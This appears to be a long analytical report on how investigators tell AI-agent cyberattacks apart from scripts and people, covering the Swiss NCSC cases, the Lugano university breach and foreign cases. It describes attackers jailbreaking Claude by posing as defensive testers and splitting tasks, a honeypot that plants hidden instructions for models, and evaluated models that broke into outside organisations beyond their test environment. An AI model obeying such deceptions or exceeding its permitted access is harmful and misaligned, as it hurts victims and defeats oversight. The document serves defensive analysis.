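An agent's behaviour may show signs of it even when its traffic contains no trace of a particular tool. The NCSC's general description of agents includes six behaviours that could serve as signs, although the agency did not present them as a test.

Investigators can see only part of this behaviour. A typical web server log contains the time of each request, the address it came from, the page requested and a code for the outcome, such as 404 for a missing page. The model's reasoning stays on the attacker's server or with the model's provider. Many logs also leave out what a visitor typed into a form, so an investigator may find 300 failed logins but not the passwords the intruder tried.

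| Behaviour | What the victim's logs might contain | Could a script do it? | Could a skilled team do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for weaknesses independently | Requests to many pages or systems in a short time | Yes, this is what scanners do | Yes, usually with a scanner |
| Choosing tools | Traces of several tools, each suited to what the last one found | Only for findings its author foresaw | Yes |
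| Evaluating results | Nothing direct, only a next request that makes sense given the last reply | Only for replies its author foresaw | Yes |
| Planning next steps | A series of actions that leads towards something valuable, such as a customer database | Yes, if the network is laid out as its author expected | Yes |
| Working in a fraction of human time | Actions seconds apart, for hours | Yes, often faster than an agent | Only with the help of scripts |
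| Switching methods when blocked | A different kind of request soon after a refusal | Yes, from a fixed list | Yes, but more slowly |

Every behaviour on the list has at least one other explanation. The claim that an agent acted "independently" is the hardest to check, because a victim's logs look the same whether or not somebody was watching the agent work.

Speed combined with sensible reactions to the unexpected is better evidence of an AI agent than either alone, because scripts are also fast and people also react sensibly. Suppose an intruder is probing a village hall's online booking form, and the form rejects a request because the date is in the wrong format. A simple script working through a fixed list would send the next item. If the same request arrives three seconds later with the date corrected, something has probably read the error message, and three seconds is very little time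 for a person to read it and type a new command.

A script could produce one such reaction if its author had seen that error before, but a script would be a much weaker explanation for twenty different reactions on systems its author had never seen.

A change of method is weaker evidence by itself, because a script can try ten methods in a fixed order without any judgement. The evidence is stronger if the new method fits the reason the old one failed. The NCSC wrote that agents "react flexibly" to defences, which suggests that they adapt in this way, but it gave no example from a Swiss case.

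Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, put more weight on timing. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the team described agents that adapt within seconds and run in parallel without human input. Each action looks like normal traffic on its own, so defenders have to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. A filter that checks requests one at a time could therefore miss the whole attack. An investigator would also use the order of events to find a reaction fitted to an error.

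### Weak passwords and known flaws

How an intruder got in is weak evidence of whether an agent was involved. Schütz told SRF that without a vulnerability "even an AI agent cannot get into a system", as quoted in YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026). Defenders can therefore protect themselves against agents by fixing the weaknesses they should have fixed anyway, but the remark doesn't help identify agents, because people and scripts need a vulnerability too.

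Britain's cybersecurity agency similarly found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools offered no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If so, investigators can't expect to find a type of break-in that only an agent could have carried out.

In the Swiss agency's notice, the passage on agents exploiting weak passwords and known flaws is about AI agents in general, but YAC News reported it as the agency's account of the Swiss cases. It is unclear whether the Swiss attackers used weak passwords.

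### Bursts, pauses and errors

The advice to look for bursts of requests and high error rates comes from a British blog post, UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), not from the Swiss notice. The two are easy to confuse because both were published on 24 November and use the term "agentic offensive frameworks". The closest recommendation in the Swiss notice is to detect deviations from established behaviour in user accounts, applications and infrastructure, which can reveal any kind of intruder.

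*Schweiz meldet erste Angriffe mit KI-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) turned the British advice into a checklist for software teams. The signs to look for in logs are bursts of requests followed by short pauses for processing, constant switching between endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests), senseless parameters and more errors than usual.

The pauses between bursts of requests follow from how an agent works. A tool may send hundreds of requests in a few seconds, and then the victim's server may receive nothing while the model processes the results and writes the next command. A simple scanner doesn't have this step, so it tends to send requests at a steady rate. A person usually needs longer to read the results, and the length of their pauses would vary widely.

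The pattern can be hard to see, however. If several agents work in parallel, one agent's requests fill another's pauses. According to Cornelißen, agents also constantly change proxies and VPNs, services that hide where traffic comes from. A burst of 600 requests may then appear in the log as 10 requests from each of 60 addresses, and an investigator would have to group them by account or session to see the burst. A script can also produce pauses, for instance if it was programmed to wait between batches to avoid triggering an alarm.

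A high error rate is weaker evidence of an agent, because ordinary scanners also produce many errors. A scanner that tries 5,000 common page names on a small website might get 4,990 error codes. The content of the failed requests may be more useful than their number. If the site has a page called "members/list" and the intruder next tries "members/export", the guess probably came from someone or something that had read the first name. A scanner would more likely try the same names on every site. Senseless parameters could point to a model that guessed wrong, although scanners also send nonsense deliberately to test whether a program crashes.

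Martin reported that the British agency considers current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders can notice such an attack without recognising that an agent is behind it. To stop an intrusion, they can block the noisy traffic without knowing what produced it, but an agency that wants to count attacks by agents needs to know whether an agent produced it.

Martin also listed the advantages the British agency sees in agents over human attackers: they are quicker, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run. Searching exhaustively while adapting to each page would be a useful sign of an agent. A person who has found one way in has little reason to test the remaining 400 pages, and a scanner that tests them all doesn't normally adapt to each one.

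These signs may not last. The British agency warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth, and an attacker may already be able to tell an agent to work slowly. Quiet agents are also less likely to be noticed, so defenders have learned about agents mostly from noisy ones. A lack of bursts and errors is therefore poor evidence that no agent was involved.

The University of Lugano is the only Swiss victim to have publicly described a sign of automation. According to Netzwoche, its logs showed that the intruder had opened all the files at once, though a script can also open many files at once.

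### Setting a trap for the model

A defender can also test for a language model directly. Reworr and Volkov did this in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), an early attempt to find AI agents among ordinary attackers. They ran a decoy server that intruders could log in to, and hid instructions for language models in the text it sent back. A conventional script ignores such text, but an agent passes it to its model, which may follow the instructions. A curious person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. An agent usually answers faster than a person can read and type.

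In about three months, the decoy recorded more than 8 million hacking attempts, among which the researchers found 8 potential AI agents. A test that wrongly flagged just one in a million ordinary attempts would produce about 8 false detections, as many as the study found in total. The real false alarm rate may be lower, since a script is very unlikely to obey a hidden instruction by accident. But nobody could measure that rate in this setting, because there was no independent way to learn what was behind each attempt.

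The test can also miss agents. A model may detect that the hidden text is a trick, or the software around it may remove suspicious text before the model receives it. The count of 8 potential agents is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum. It is also out of date, since the study took place well before anyone could download ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI.

The method also works only if the decoy is in place before the intruder arrives, because an investigator who receives the logs a week later can't ask the intruder a question. Unless a Swiss victim happened to be running such a decoy, the evidence must have come from ordinary records or from the attacker's side.

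Cornelißen recommends a simpler decoy, the honeytoken, which is a fake password or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If a museum leaves a false administrator password in an old configuration file and somebody tries to log in with it, the museum can be fairly sure that an intruder has read the file. The attempt alone doesn't show whether the intruder was a person, a script or an agent, although the time between reading the file and trying the password might be a clue.

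### How much the signs add up to

A calculation with invented numbers shows why one sign can be nearly worthless and another very useful. An investigator is examining attacks that each came from either an agent or a script. Before looking at the logs, the investigator believes that 5 per cent came from agents.

- Machine speed appears in 95 per cent of agent attacks and 60 per cent of scripted ones.
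- A change of method fitted to a specific error appears in 70 per cent of agent attacks and 5 per cent of scripted ones.

Among 4,000 such attacks, the numbers work out as follows.

| Attacks that remain | By agents | By scripts | Chance of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| With machine speed | 190 | 2,280 | About 8% |
| With machine speed and a fitted change of method | 133 | 114 | About 54% |

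Machine speed barely changes the result, although almost every agent has it, because most scripts have it too. What counts is the ratio between the two percentages. For speed it is 95/60, or about 1.6, and for the fitted change it is 70/5, or 14. The same calculation in terms of odds is

(5/95) × (95/60) × (70/5) ≈ 1.17,

and odds of 1.17 to 1 correspond to a chance of about 54 per cent.

This is still far from "confirmed". Another sign as strong as the fitted change, perhaps an ARTEX console at the address the attack came from, would raise the chance to about 94 per cent.

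Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that scripted attacks with a fitted change of method are no more likely to be fast than other scripted attacks, and likewise for agent attacks. This is doubtful, because a script that can handle many different errors is probably the work of a skilled author, who would also have made it fast. If every script with a fitted change also worked at machine speed, 190 scripted attacks would remain in the last row instead of 114, and the chance of an agent would be 41 per cent.

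The example also leaves out people. Suppose 400 of the 3,800 non-agent attacks came from skilled people who used their own scripts for the tedious parts, and that 30 per cent of these attacks ran at machine speed and 90 per cent included a fitted change of method. If the two signs are still assumed to be independent, the attacks showing both would include 133 by agents, 108 by people and 102 by scripts. The chance that such an attack came from an agent would fall to 39 per cent. An investigator who considers only agents and scripts will therefore be too confident that an agent was responsible.

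The prior chance that an attack came from an agent matters at least as much. If it is 1 per cent, the two signs in the original example raise it to only 18 per cent, but if it is 25 per cent, they raise it to 88. Nobody has published a reliable figure for Switzerland. YAC News reported that operators of critical infrastructure sent the agency 200 reports in the first half of 2026, or about eight a week. Three of Schütz's five cases came from such operators. If those three arrived in a single week on top of the usual eight, agents would account for about a quarter of that week's reports. But this estimate assumes that the agency identified the three cases correctly, so it can't be used as evidence that it did.

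Researchers could replace the invented percentages with real ones by having known agents, scripts and human testers attack identical copies of a system, then asking analysts to tell them apart from the logs alone. They would need to update the results regularly, because agents and scripts both change.

### The indicators the agency does not publish

The technical indicators that the NCSC shares with operators of critical infrastructure may be much better evidence than behaviour. The NCSC's notice gives no reason for keeping them from the public.

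One argument for keeping the signs secret is that attackers would adapt if they were published. If the agency published a piece of text that an open-source tool includes in its requests, the tool's users could remove it the same day. The indicator would then stop working for everyone who relied on it, such as a power company. Sharing it with a limited group may keep it useful for longer. The argument is weaker for behaviour such as reacting to errors within seconds, because an attacker who hides that behaviour loses some of the advantage of using an agent.

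Other agencies have published more. The FBI's warning about ARTEX on 13 November included indicators of compromise, according to *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, a page from the security company Arete. The British advice on behaviour is also public. Withholding the Swiss indicators protects very little if they largely repeat what the FBI published. The case for secrecy is stronger if they come from the Swiss attacks, because the attackers may not know what they left behind.

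Keeping the indicators secret also has drawbacks. The first victims included small and medium-sized companies, but the notice mentions sharing indicators only with operators of critical infrastructure. A joinery with 30 employees would have to rely on its security provider, the FBI's list or general advice. Outside researchers can't test the indicators either, for example to see whether any also match conventional tools.

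The press has not explained how anyone recognised the agents. Keystone-SDA's December story, as published by Inside IT, includes a spokeswoman's answers about the number of attacks and the agency's confidentiality policy, but no such explanation.

The agency could reveal more without helping attackers much. It could publish how many of its cases rest on a tool's signature, how many on behaviour and how many only on the victim's judgement. It could also state how often its indicators produce false alarms on ordinary traffic. Outsiders could then judge how much confidence to place in the word "confirmed".

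## The University of Lugano breach

The University of Lugano is the only Swiss victim to have publicly described any of its evidence. The university, officially the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), is in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino.

The university announced the breach on the afternoon of 19 November 2026, according to laRegione's *Attacco hacker all'Università della Svizzera italiana* (2026). That was five days before the NCSC's notice. Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. Between 9 and 17 November, intruders used a flaw in an online form system's software to reach data on a university server. The university used the system for some job applications, scholarship requests and surveys, and the server held people's answers and the documents they attached.

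Press reports of the announcement did not mention AI. A day later, in Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), Alan Valnegri, the university's operational director, called the breach a new-generation attack and attributed it to AI agents.

### How the university noticed, and what it told people

Valnegri said the intruders had left traces in the form system and caused a disruption, which alerted the university. The university probably discovered the breach around 17 November, the last day of access. It said it had ended the incident "immediately", which must mean immediately after the discovery, since the intruders had first got in about eight days earlier.

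The university's IT department secured the server. The university informed the authorities and the people whose data might be at risk, and brought in outside specialists. It was still investigating the cause and extent of the breach and how sensitive the data were, which would take several more weeks according to Ticinonews' *Incidente informatico all'USI* (2026).

Sources differ on what the figure of 8,000 users counts. In Corriere del Ticino's headline, it is the number of users the university had warned. In Netzwoche's summary of a report by the broadcaster SRF, published on 2 December, it is roughly the number whose data the attackers took. These could be the same people, but a careful university would warn everyone whose data were on the server, even without proof that the data had been copied, so 8,000 may be an upper limit on the number whose data were taken. Some of the 8,000 may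 have only a slight connection with the university, such as a past job application.

The university advised people to watch for unexpected emails, phone calls and messages, not to open suspicious links or attachments, and to make sure who was asking before giving out passwords or personal information. It advised anyone asked for identity documents, bank details or a payment to check with the university through its official channels. Valnegri told SRF that the greatest danger was identity theft, in which a criminal uses the stolen data to apply for something in the victim's name at a bank, an insurer or a public office. A job application is useful for this because it usually contains a date of birth, an address and a signature.

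### The case for an AI agent

Valnegri said, according to Netzwoche, that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and used a flaw in the form-building software. Valnegri also cited the system logs as a sign of an automated attack, because the attacker had accessed all the files at the same time.

The logs are evidence of automation, but an ordinary script is automated too, so they support a weaker claim than the one Valnegri made on 20 November. "Automated agent" is also vaguer than "AI agent" and could describe any program that runs by itself. The softer wording may come from Valnegri, SRF or Netzwoche, so it doesn't show that the university had become less sure.

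The search for a flaw is also weak evidence of an AI agent. Valnegri told Corriere del Ticino that people with a grudge against an institution used to carry out such attacks, whereas AI agents now watch the internet constantly for vulnerabilities. But conventional scanners do this too, and their users may not know that a university is among the results. That nobody seems to have singled out the university is therefore no reason to suspect an agent rather than a scanner.

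It would help to know whether the flaw was already public. If the software's maker had published a fix in October, for example, an attacker could have written a script to exploit the flaw and run it against every unpatched copy. If the flaw was previously unknown, a language model is a more serious candidate for having found it. In Corriere del Ticino's *Gli agenti IA?* (2026), Stefano Zanero, a professor of computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, said that generative AI can find vulnerabilities in code and write programs to exploit them. A skilled person can do this too, and the press reports identify neither the software nor the flaw.

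Zanero's description of agents, which was general and not about the university, loosely fits the breach. He compared an attack by agents to one by dozens of hackers who are rather drunk and not very good, but persistent and cheap. They get in somewhat at random, and simple attacks work on many companies. An intruder who alerts the owner by breaking a form system sounds like one of these hackers, but a badly written script can also break a form system, perhaps by sending it thousands of test entries.

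### What simultaneous access shows

A person clicking on files one by one could not open thousands at once. If the server held 8,000 documents, someone who needed ten seconds for each would take about 22 hours to download them all. A script that fetched 20 at a time, at half a second each, would finish in a little over three minutes.

If the form system numbered its attachments, the script would need only a few lines of code to request each one in order. Programmers routinely write similar code, often for innocent purposes such as moving a photo collection to a new website.

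The access might not have required a script. Someone who controls a server can type one command to pack a whole folder into a single file, which makes the server read everything in the folder within seconds. Some form systems also give administrators an export button. Whether either explanation fits depends on which logs Valnegri meant, because a web server's log would show one large download, while a record of file access could show thousands of files.

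"At the same time" is also imprecise. If it means within one second, that would imply a program or a single command handled all the files, but if it means within one night, somebody could have worked through them in batches.

A more basic problem is that an AI agent would probably copy the files the same way as any other attacker. A model that decided on each of 8,000 downloads separately would be slow and expensive, so a sensible agent would write a short script and run it. The copying stage then looks the same in the logs whether a person or a model wrote the script. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of agents and 90 per cent of scripts that get this far copy everything at once. An investigator who put the chance of an agent at 20 per cent before reading the logs would raise it to 21 per cent.

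Copying everything also requires no choice between files. Taking the scholarship documents and leaving the surveys would have suggested that the intruder understood what the folders contained. But the lack of selection is only weak evidence against the intruder being an agent, since taking everything is easy and a thief can sort it later.

### The unexplained week

The dates could be more informative than the simultaneous access. The university's announcement described access "between" 9 and 17 November, which could mean continuous access for eight days. Corriere del Ticino's interview article described a theft "on" 9 and 17 November, which suggests two separate visits. The difference may only be a journalist's shorthand.

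If there were two visits, the same attacker may have come back, a second one may have found the same flaw, or the first may have sold access to the second. In Corriere del Ticino's *Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche* (2026), the NCSC included the resale of access to other criminals among the possible aims of cyberattacks in general. The visitor on 9 November could have been an agent and the one on 17 November a person, or the reverse, and in either case a single label for the whole breach would be wrong.

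Zanero said that, once inside, agents explore systems, gain privileges and begin to extract data faster than a human. The logs could show whether the Lugano intruder moved that fast. If the intruder copied the files within minutes of first using the flaw, the whole attack ran at machine speed. If the two events were several days apart, a person may have been making the decisions, although an agent's operator could also have paused it or left its results unread. The press reports don't say when in the eight days the intruder copied the files.

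### Records that would settle more

Evidence of a model would have to come from the stages at which the intruder had something to decide.

| Stage of the attack | What Valnegri said about it, according to the press | What would suggest that a model chose the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form system | An automated agent apparently searched the network | Very little, because scanners find such systems too |
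| Using the flaw | The flaw was in the form software, and the intruder caused a disruption | Failed requests, each corrected within seconds to suit the last error message |
| Exploring the server | Nothing specific | Commands built on names or passwords that the intruder had only just found there |
| Copying the files | The intruder accessed all of them at the same time | Almost nothing, because an agent would probably use a script |

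At the second stage, the corrections would have to fit this form. Suppose the form rejected the intruder's upload because a required field was empty, and five seconds later the intruder resubmitted it with the field filled in plausibly, in Italian. A script written for thousands of sites would be unlikely to do that.

The third stage could provide even better evidence if the flaw let the intruder run commands and the server recorded them. For example, the intruder might list a folder, open a settings file with an unusual name, find the database password in it and use the password in the next command. A general script could not have included the file's name in advance. If the steps were only a few seconds apart, it is also unlikely that a person typed the commands.

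The intruder's address would also be worth checking. Valnegri expected the trail to end at servers in places that guarantee anonymity, and named the Netherlands as an example. That would probably prevent investigators from identifying the attacker, but they could still ask the companies that scan for ARTEX consoles whether they had seen one at that address between 9 and 17 November. A match would be far stronger evidence of an agent than the simultaneous downloads.

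The press accounts of the university's announcement and of Valnegri's remarks contain no evidence of this kind, such as log extracts, addresses, commands or names of tools. The university may be withholding such evidence while the investigation continues, which would be normal. Valnegri blamed AI agents before the forensic analysis was finished, so he may have relied on early findings he did not describe, or on an impression.

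The university also has a mild incentive to blame AI, because a breach by a new kind of attacker sounds less avoidable than one by a conventional scanner, although it would have had to fix the same flaw to stop either. Nothing suggests that Valnegri was insincere, and he spoke openly about the flaw in the university's own software. An AI agent is a plausible explanation, mostly because the number of exposed attack tools was growing quickly in November 2026, but the evidence the university has described adds very little support.

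### The link to the official count

The NCSC has never named the university, in keeping with its confidentiality policy. Corriere del Ticino asked the agency about the five cases known on 26 November. Six days after publishing its interview with Valnegri, the newspaper wrote that it had no information on the organisations, sectors or cantons involved.

The agency's December list includes one successful attack on an educational institution, as Inside IT reported. Netzwoche treats this entry as the Lugano attack, writing that the agency names no victims but that the university had made "the attack" public itself.

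The University of Lugano is probably the educational institution on the list. It is the only such institution listed, the attack on it succeeded, and the university had publicly blamed AI agents. The dates also fit, because the university had informed the authorities by 19 November and the NCSC wrote on 24 November that its first reports had arrived "in recent days". Reports of the university's announcement don't specify which authorities, but universities are among the institutions that must report data leaks to the NCSC. Still, another school or university could have had a similar attack without announcing it, and only the NCSC or the University of Lugano could rule that out.

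If the entry is Lugano, the agency may simply have accepted the university's view, in which case its count isn't independent evidence for Valnegri's explanation. The university may also have got the idea from someone else. Valnegri can't have taken it from the agency's notice, which came out four days after his interview, but the university was already working with the authorities and outside specialists, and one of them may have suggested an AI agent first.

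## How AI agents have been identified in other attacks

Investigators of several attacks outside Switzerland have published much better evidence than the NCSC or the University of Lugano has. One team worked for the company that supplied the language model. Others found the attacker's server or had a victim's detailed logs. Each team could see only some parts of the attack it investigated.

### The AI company's records

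Many models run only in their developer's data centres. An attacker who uses one has to send it every instruction and result over the internet, so the developer can see what the attacker asked for and which commands the model wrote in reply.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such investigation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming tool Claude Code. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

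Human attackers chose the targets. They got Claude to take part by pretending the work was a defensive test for a legitimate security company, and their software split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The attackers approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

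Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation or the unit of work. The figure is probably not a share of time. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in these examples, while Anthropic put their share of total effort in the campaign at 10 to 20 per cent. The time people spent setting up the attacks may explain the difference.

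The pace is good evidence that nobody approved every command. At its peak, the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to read. Anthropic's summary first said "thousands of requests per second", an error the company corrected a day later. The pace doesn't show, however, whether AI did 80 per cent of the work or 95. Anthropic also argued that Claude must have been analysing the stolen data, because a lot of data went in and little text came out. This is weaker evidence that people were uninvolved, because a person asking for a one-page summary of a long document would produce the same pattern.

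Anthropic's records cover only the use of Claude, so they leave out anything the attackers did with another model or by hand. Claude also sometimes listed passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so investigators could not rely on its own reports of success.

The records of the company that runs a model are the strongest available evidence of whether the model was involved in an attack, because a script or a skilled person can look like an agent in a victim's logs but not in those records.

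Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report because it contains no technical indicators. An organisation that feared it was one of the 30 targets had nothing to search for in its logs, and outsiders could not check the account. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission in the report, but wrote that it had notified authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, whose traces would match many legitimate security tests, but a list of the addresses they used would still have helped.

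The NCSC didn't publish its indicators either, but Anthropic at least published a 13-page account of what the attackers and the model did.

An AI company has the fullest records when it runs the model itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026). A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the open internet. Anthropic was running the models, so no one had to infer from the victims' logs that a model was responsible.

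Records of this kind may exist for some of the Swiss attacks. ARTEX has no model of its own, so if somebody used it against a Swiss canton, the company that supplied the model may have stored the instructions. If the canton's log contained an unusual request at 14:03:12, and the company's records showed a model writing exactly that request one second earlier, that would come close to proof. The NCSC's notice doesn't mention any such records, and Swiss investigators might find them hard to obtain if the company is abroad.

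### The attacker's own servers

Attackers sometimes leave their own files unprotected. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes an attacker's server that anyone on the internet could read. Team Cymru started its search for CyberStrikeAI from one of the two addresses in the report.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries through login pages that were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. They believed the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money and with limited skills.

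The server held several kinds of evidence:

- Attack plans written by a model, with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates.
- Source code for the attacker's own tools. It contained comments that only repeated the names of functions, and its author had put more effort into formatting than into making the tools work reliably. Amazon treated both as signs that a model had written the code.
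- Configuration files from victims' firewalls, which linked the server to actual break-ins.
- The attacker's notes, including a record of repeated failures against systems that had been kept up to date.

The attacker had used at least two commercial AI services, according to the investigators, who did not name them. In one instance, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked it for a plan to get into more systems.

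This is very good evidence that the attacker used AI, but poor evidence of an AI agent. Someone who follows a plan or runs a script that a model wrote is still choosing the steps or leaving them to fixed rules. Amazon's investigators also found that the attacker had trouble adapting when a system differed from the plan. An agent would have passed the unexpected result back to its model and tried something else. The scale doesn't show that an agent was involved either, because 600 firewalls in 39 days is about 15 a day, which an ordinary script could manage.

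Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI at one of the addresses, which suggests that the attacker also had an agent framework. It is unclear how many of the 600 break-ins the framework carried out, if any. Neither group of investigators could have determined this alone, since Amazon's report doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI and Team Cymru didn't have the files.

The AWS report warns that indicators are of limited use against this attacker, who relied on open-source tools that security testers also use.

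In the autumn, Google's investigators found a more autonomous system, which they called "exploit_agent". Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November, eight days before the Swiss notice. Otto (2026) describes the system in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. It combined several AI agents that studied security updates for widely used software, worked out which weaknesses the updates fixed and attacked systems that still had those weaknesses. Victims' data on the attacker's server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

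Google's analysts believed this was the first attack in which AI had carried out the entire intrusion without human involvement. Investigators can tell from the code that the system was able to run unattended, but to establish that it did, they would also need a record of the run, such as a log with no human input. Otto's article doesn't mention one. A person had certainly set the system up, because a configuration file had instructions for the user on where to enter the access keys for the AI services.

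The comments in that file were in Russian, and Google's description of the attackers as Russian-speaking is based on comments like these. The investigators did not name a group or a state. The comments are evidence about who wrote the code, but someone else may have run it.

The system used both models from AI companies and models that ran on the attackers' own hardware. No AI company has records of how a locally hosted model was used, so the instructions may survive only on the attacker's server.

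Otto reported that Google also observed the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an analysis by the security company TrendAI. Such an exact figure probably comes from the attacker's side, since a victim's logs contain requests and not the number of agents behind them.

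### The victim's logs

The best test so far of what a victim can learn from its own logs came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. Over a weekend, the intruder had collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers.

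The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It found thousands of separate actions, spread over many short-lived computing environments, and thought that the intruder's software was based on a framework for security research. It didn't publish the log entries or explain how it had ruled out a conventional script. Speed alone would not have ruled one out, because over 48 hours the events would have averaged about one every ten seconds, which a script could also manage.

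Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the intrusion happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models. OpenAI's statement confirmed that Hugging Face had been right about the agent, even though OpenAI had a strong reason not to accept the blame.

However, Hugging Face had not worked out who was responsible, and it could not tell from the logs that the intruder came from another company's safety test. It wrote that it did not know which model the intruder had used, and suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. It had also reported the incident to the police.

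By the end of July, the public had evidence from both the victim and the AI company. Fortune (2026) described a 23-page report by Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed, and a short update from OpenAI on its own part in the incident. A victim's logs of what happened on its systems, combined with an AI company's records of what its model was doing at the time, make it unlikely that a script or a human team carried out the attack.

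One correct identification doesn't show how often victims are right. OpenAI could confirm this one because it had run the models. Criminals have no reason to come forward when a victim correctly blames an agent, and nobody can confirm the victim's claim if the attack was actually carried out by a script. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise in AI and had software that used language models to sort security alerts, while a small town's IT department might have neither.

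Even Hugging Face had trouble analyzing the log. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A Swiss victim without such a model may need much longer to find out whether an agent was involved.

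### First cases in other countries

Spain announced a first case ten weeks before Switzerland did. On 15 September 2026, the country's data protection authority, the AEPD, said it had received its first report of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent (Vázquez Paredes, 2026, *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*).

According to Markovic, the agent first scanned files for weaknesses and then logged in. It searched an application on its own until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and reach invoices. El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* adds that the agent used a well-known language model. Server logs don't normally contain a model's name, so the victim may have had other evidence, or the attacking program may have identified itself in its requests.

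The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, said the information came from the affected organisation's own report and needed further analysis. He called the case a significant sign, but not enough to establish a trend.

Spain's AEPD described the steps of the attack and named its source, but did not vouch for the conclusion. Switzerland's NCSC called its cases confirmed without giving any steps or a source. The Spanish approach lets readers judge the evidence themselves, and Markovic's article shows that an attack can be outlined publicly without naming the victim. The NCSC may well have stronger evidence, since "confirmed" suggests that somebody did more than pass on a victim's report.

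Both authorities used "first" to mean the first report they had received. Anthropic and Google made broader claims. Anthropic believed its 2025 case was the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. A year later, Google said an attack was the first with no human involved in the intrusion. The two claims are compatible because people still approved the important steps in Anthropic's case.

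Google's claim is harder to reconcile with an Israeli company's claim, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, which is much the same but concerns an attack on Taiwan's government. The two attacks can't both have been the first of their kind unless the companies meant different things by autonomy. Both claims also come from private companies, and of these cases, only the Spanish and Swiss ones rest on an announcement by a national authority.

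### How the Swiss evidence compares

A common standard would make such claims easier to compare. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) grades published reports of attacks in which the attackers used, or may have used, AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023.

| Grade | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A statement by the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with evidence such as company records, recovered prompts or forensic detail | 146 |
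| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand | 33 |

The site classes 197 of these attacks as AI assisting a person, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by AI on its own. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the 289, so for most of them the public depends on a single organisation's account, as it does in Switzerland.

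The list was a week old when the NCSC published its notice. By the site's definition, a government's statement qualifies for the top grade only if some evidence comes with it. The NCSC has published none for its cases, so its "confirmed" does not clearly meet that standard, although its unpublished evidence might. Lugano is a borderline case. The victim has made a statement and mentioned its logs, but the one detail it gave from them fits a script as well as an AI agent.

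The table below sets the Swiss cases beside the others.

| Vantage point | Case | Published evidence of AI use | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's records | Campaign through Claude, 2025 (Anthropic) | A detailed account of the attackers' requests and the model's actions, but no raw records or indicators | How Anthropic calculated the model's share of the work, and what the attackers did outside Claude |
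| Attacker's server | FortiGate firewalls, 2026 (AWS) | Plans and code written by a model, and the attacker's notes | Whether an agent carried out any of the break-ins |
| Attacker's server | French websites, 2026 (Otto) | Software built to find and exploit weaknesses unattended | Whether a person intervened during the attacks |
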